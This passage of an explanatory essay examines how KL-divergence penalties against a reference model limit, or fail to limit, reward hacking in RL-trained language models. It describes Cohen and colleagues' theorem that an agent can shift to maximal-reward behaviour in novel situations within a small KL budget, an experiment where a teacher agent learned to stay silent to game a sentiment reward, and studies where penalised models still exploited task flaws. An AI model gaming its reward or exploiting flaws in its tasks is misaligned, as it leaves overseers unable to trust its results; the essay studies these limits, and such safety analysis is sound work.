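Another option is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the probability ratio π/π₀ under the new model, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to 100 million as the answers get rarer, while KL shrinks. In the five environments tested in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a chi-squared penalty often prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty did.

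### When the reference is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to a reference model that imitates trustworthy people without staying close to the people themselves. People sometimes justify a KL penalty by assuming otherwise. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but their imitator takes it once in 1,000 attempts because its data didn't rule the action out. A new model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite reverse KL divergence from the people.

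Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program the explanation needs. Any program that imitates people has a slightly longer variant that imitates them until something happens that has never happened before, then pursues maximum reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the longer one keeps some weight. If the added instructions take 100 bits, an agent that follows the longer program diverges from the imitator by at most about 69 nats over its whole lifetime. A model that differs from its reference by 0.01 nats per token reaches that total in about 7,000 tokens.

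More data barely helps, because new situations that are simple to describe never run out. But the theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires an imitator with unlimited computing power and an agent that can find the high-reward strategy, and the result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a weaker version of the effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral, without further fine-tuning, as both the reference model and a simulated student. They then trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Every fixed penalty coefficient they tried either stopped the agent from learning or left the penalty outweighed by the reward once the agent found a good strategy. They therefore built the agent's network so that its total divergence from the reference could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20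 nats per conversation.

With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and silence earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, after which silence was the likely continuation and added little more. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

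In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token. The evidence comes from six agents trained with one crude reward, and the team discarded a seventh because it had not learned to earn much reward. Still, it shows that a budget of 10 or 20 nats can allow a wholesale change in behaviour.

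This argument doesn't weaken the lower bound on the refusal rate, which depends on how often the reference model refuses, not on whom it imitates. The argument matters for requests unlike any the developer has tested, because the reference model's chance of complying with them is unknown and could be well above 1 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the trusted people's behavior gives it. If the true explanation is among them, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this reference also stays within that budget of the trusted people. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such a model.

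### Plans and style

Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher is relevant to a dispute over what a KL penalty restrains. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that modern reinforcement learning makes extreme strategies less likely because it mostly shifts probability between familiar actions. In the post's example, a machine is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building. The post predicts that a model trained this way would carry her through the door rather than blow up the building, unless strategies like blowing it up had worked for the model before.

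According to one reply to the post, the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence. It keeps the text natural but does little to restrain the model's plans, so a model could write well-written paragraphs that conclude in favour of cheating.

The inequality applies to plans as well as to wording. If the reference model would adopt some plan in one answer out of a million, a model that always adopts it must diverge from the reference by at least 13.8 nats. Whether the penalty prevents this depends on λ. Suppose the plan earns 1 point more than the alternatives and the penalty acts on whole answers. The optimal model then adopts the plan in about seven answers in a million at λ = 0.5, but in 99.8 per cent of answers at λ = 0.05.

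Staying near known behaviour therefore makes extreme strategies less likely, as claimed in the post, but at the small coefficients in current use the effect can be negligible. The answer is right that a plan adds little divergence relative to its importance. Spread over a 4,000-token answer, a divergence of 13.8 nats is about 0.003 nats per token, which a slight change in style could easily exceed. The penalty also depends on how unusual a plan is, not on how much harm it would do.

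Experiments have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *Preliminary investigation KL penalties in RL can increase*, found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. But Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty with a weight of 0.05 removed the exploit in their experiments on programming problems. The set-ups differ too much to say why the results differ.

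Small changes also add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose a cautious driving policy on a cliff road has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal turn at each step, and training raises this to 1 per cent. The divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance of an accident within 100 steps rises from 10 to 63 per cent. *Correlated Proxies* instead penalises changes in the situations the agent ends up in, such as a patient's glucose levels. This consistently worked better than penalising changes in the agent's actions. The forum post also concedes that the ideal would be to minimise changes in outcomes rather than actions.

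### Inherited faults

The penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, including its mistakes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. At the optimum, a false claim that appears in 5 per cent of the reference model's answers will still appear in 5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers if the reward doesn't depend on it.

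A reward that does penalise the claim still has to outweigh the reference-model penalty. If the reward deducts 1 point for the claim, the claim's probability at the optimum falls from 5 to 0.7 per cent at λ = 0.5, but only to 4.1 per cent at λ = 5. A coefficient large enough to preserve refusals when the reward favours complying would also preserve the false claim.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once a model is near the penalised optimum, making its bad outputs rarer must lower the objective that training maximises. The reduction can be very small. With λ at 0.05, removing an output that makes up 1 per cent of the optimal model's answers lowers the objective by 0.0005 points, so a modest extra penalty on that output would justify removing it.

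Dropping an occasional behaviour adds little to the reverse KL, so eliminating the false claim entirely adds only 0.05 nats. Adding a good behaviour that the reference model rarely shows requires a much larger divergence. If the reference model refuses only 1 per cent of some class of dangerous requests, training it to refuse 99 per cent adds at least 4.5 nats, the same minimum as for a change from 99 per cent to 1 per cent.
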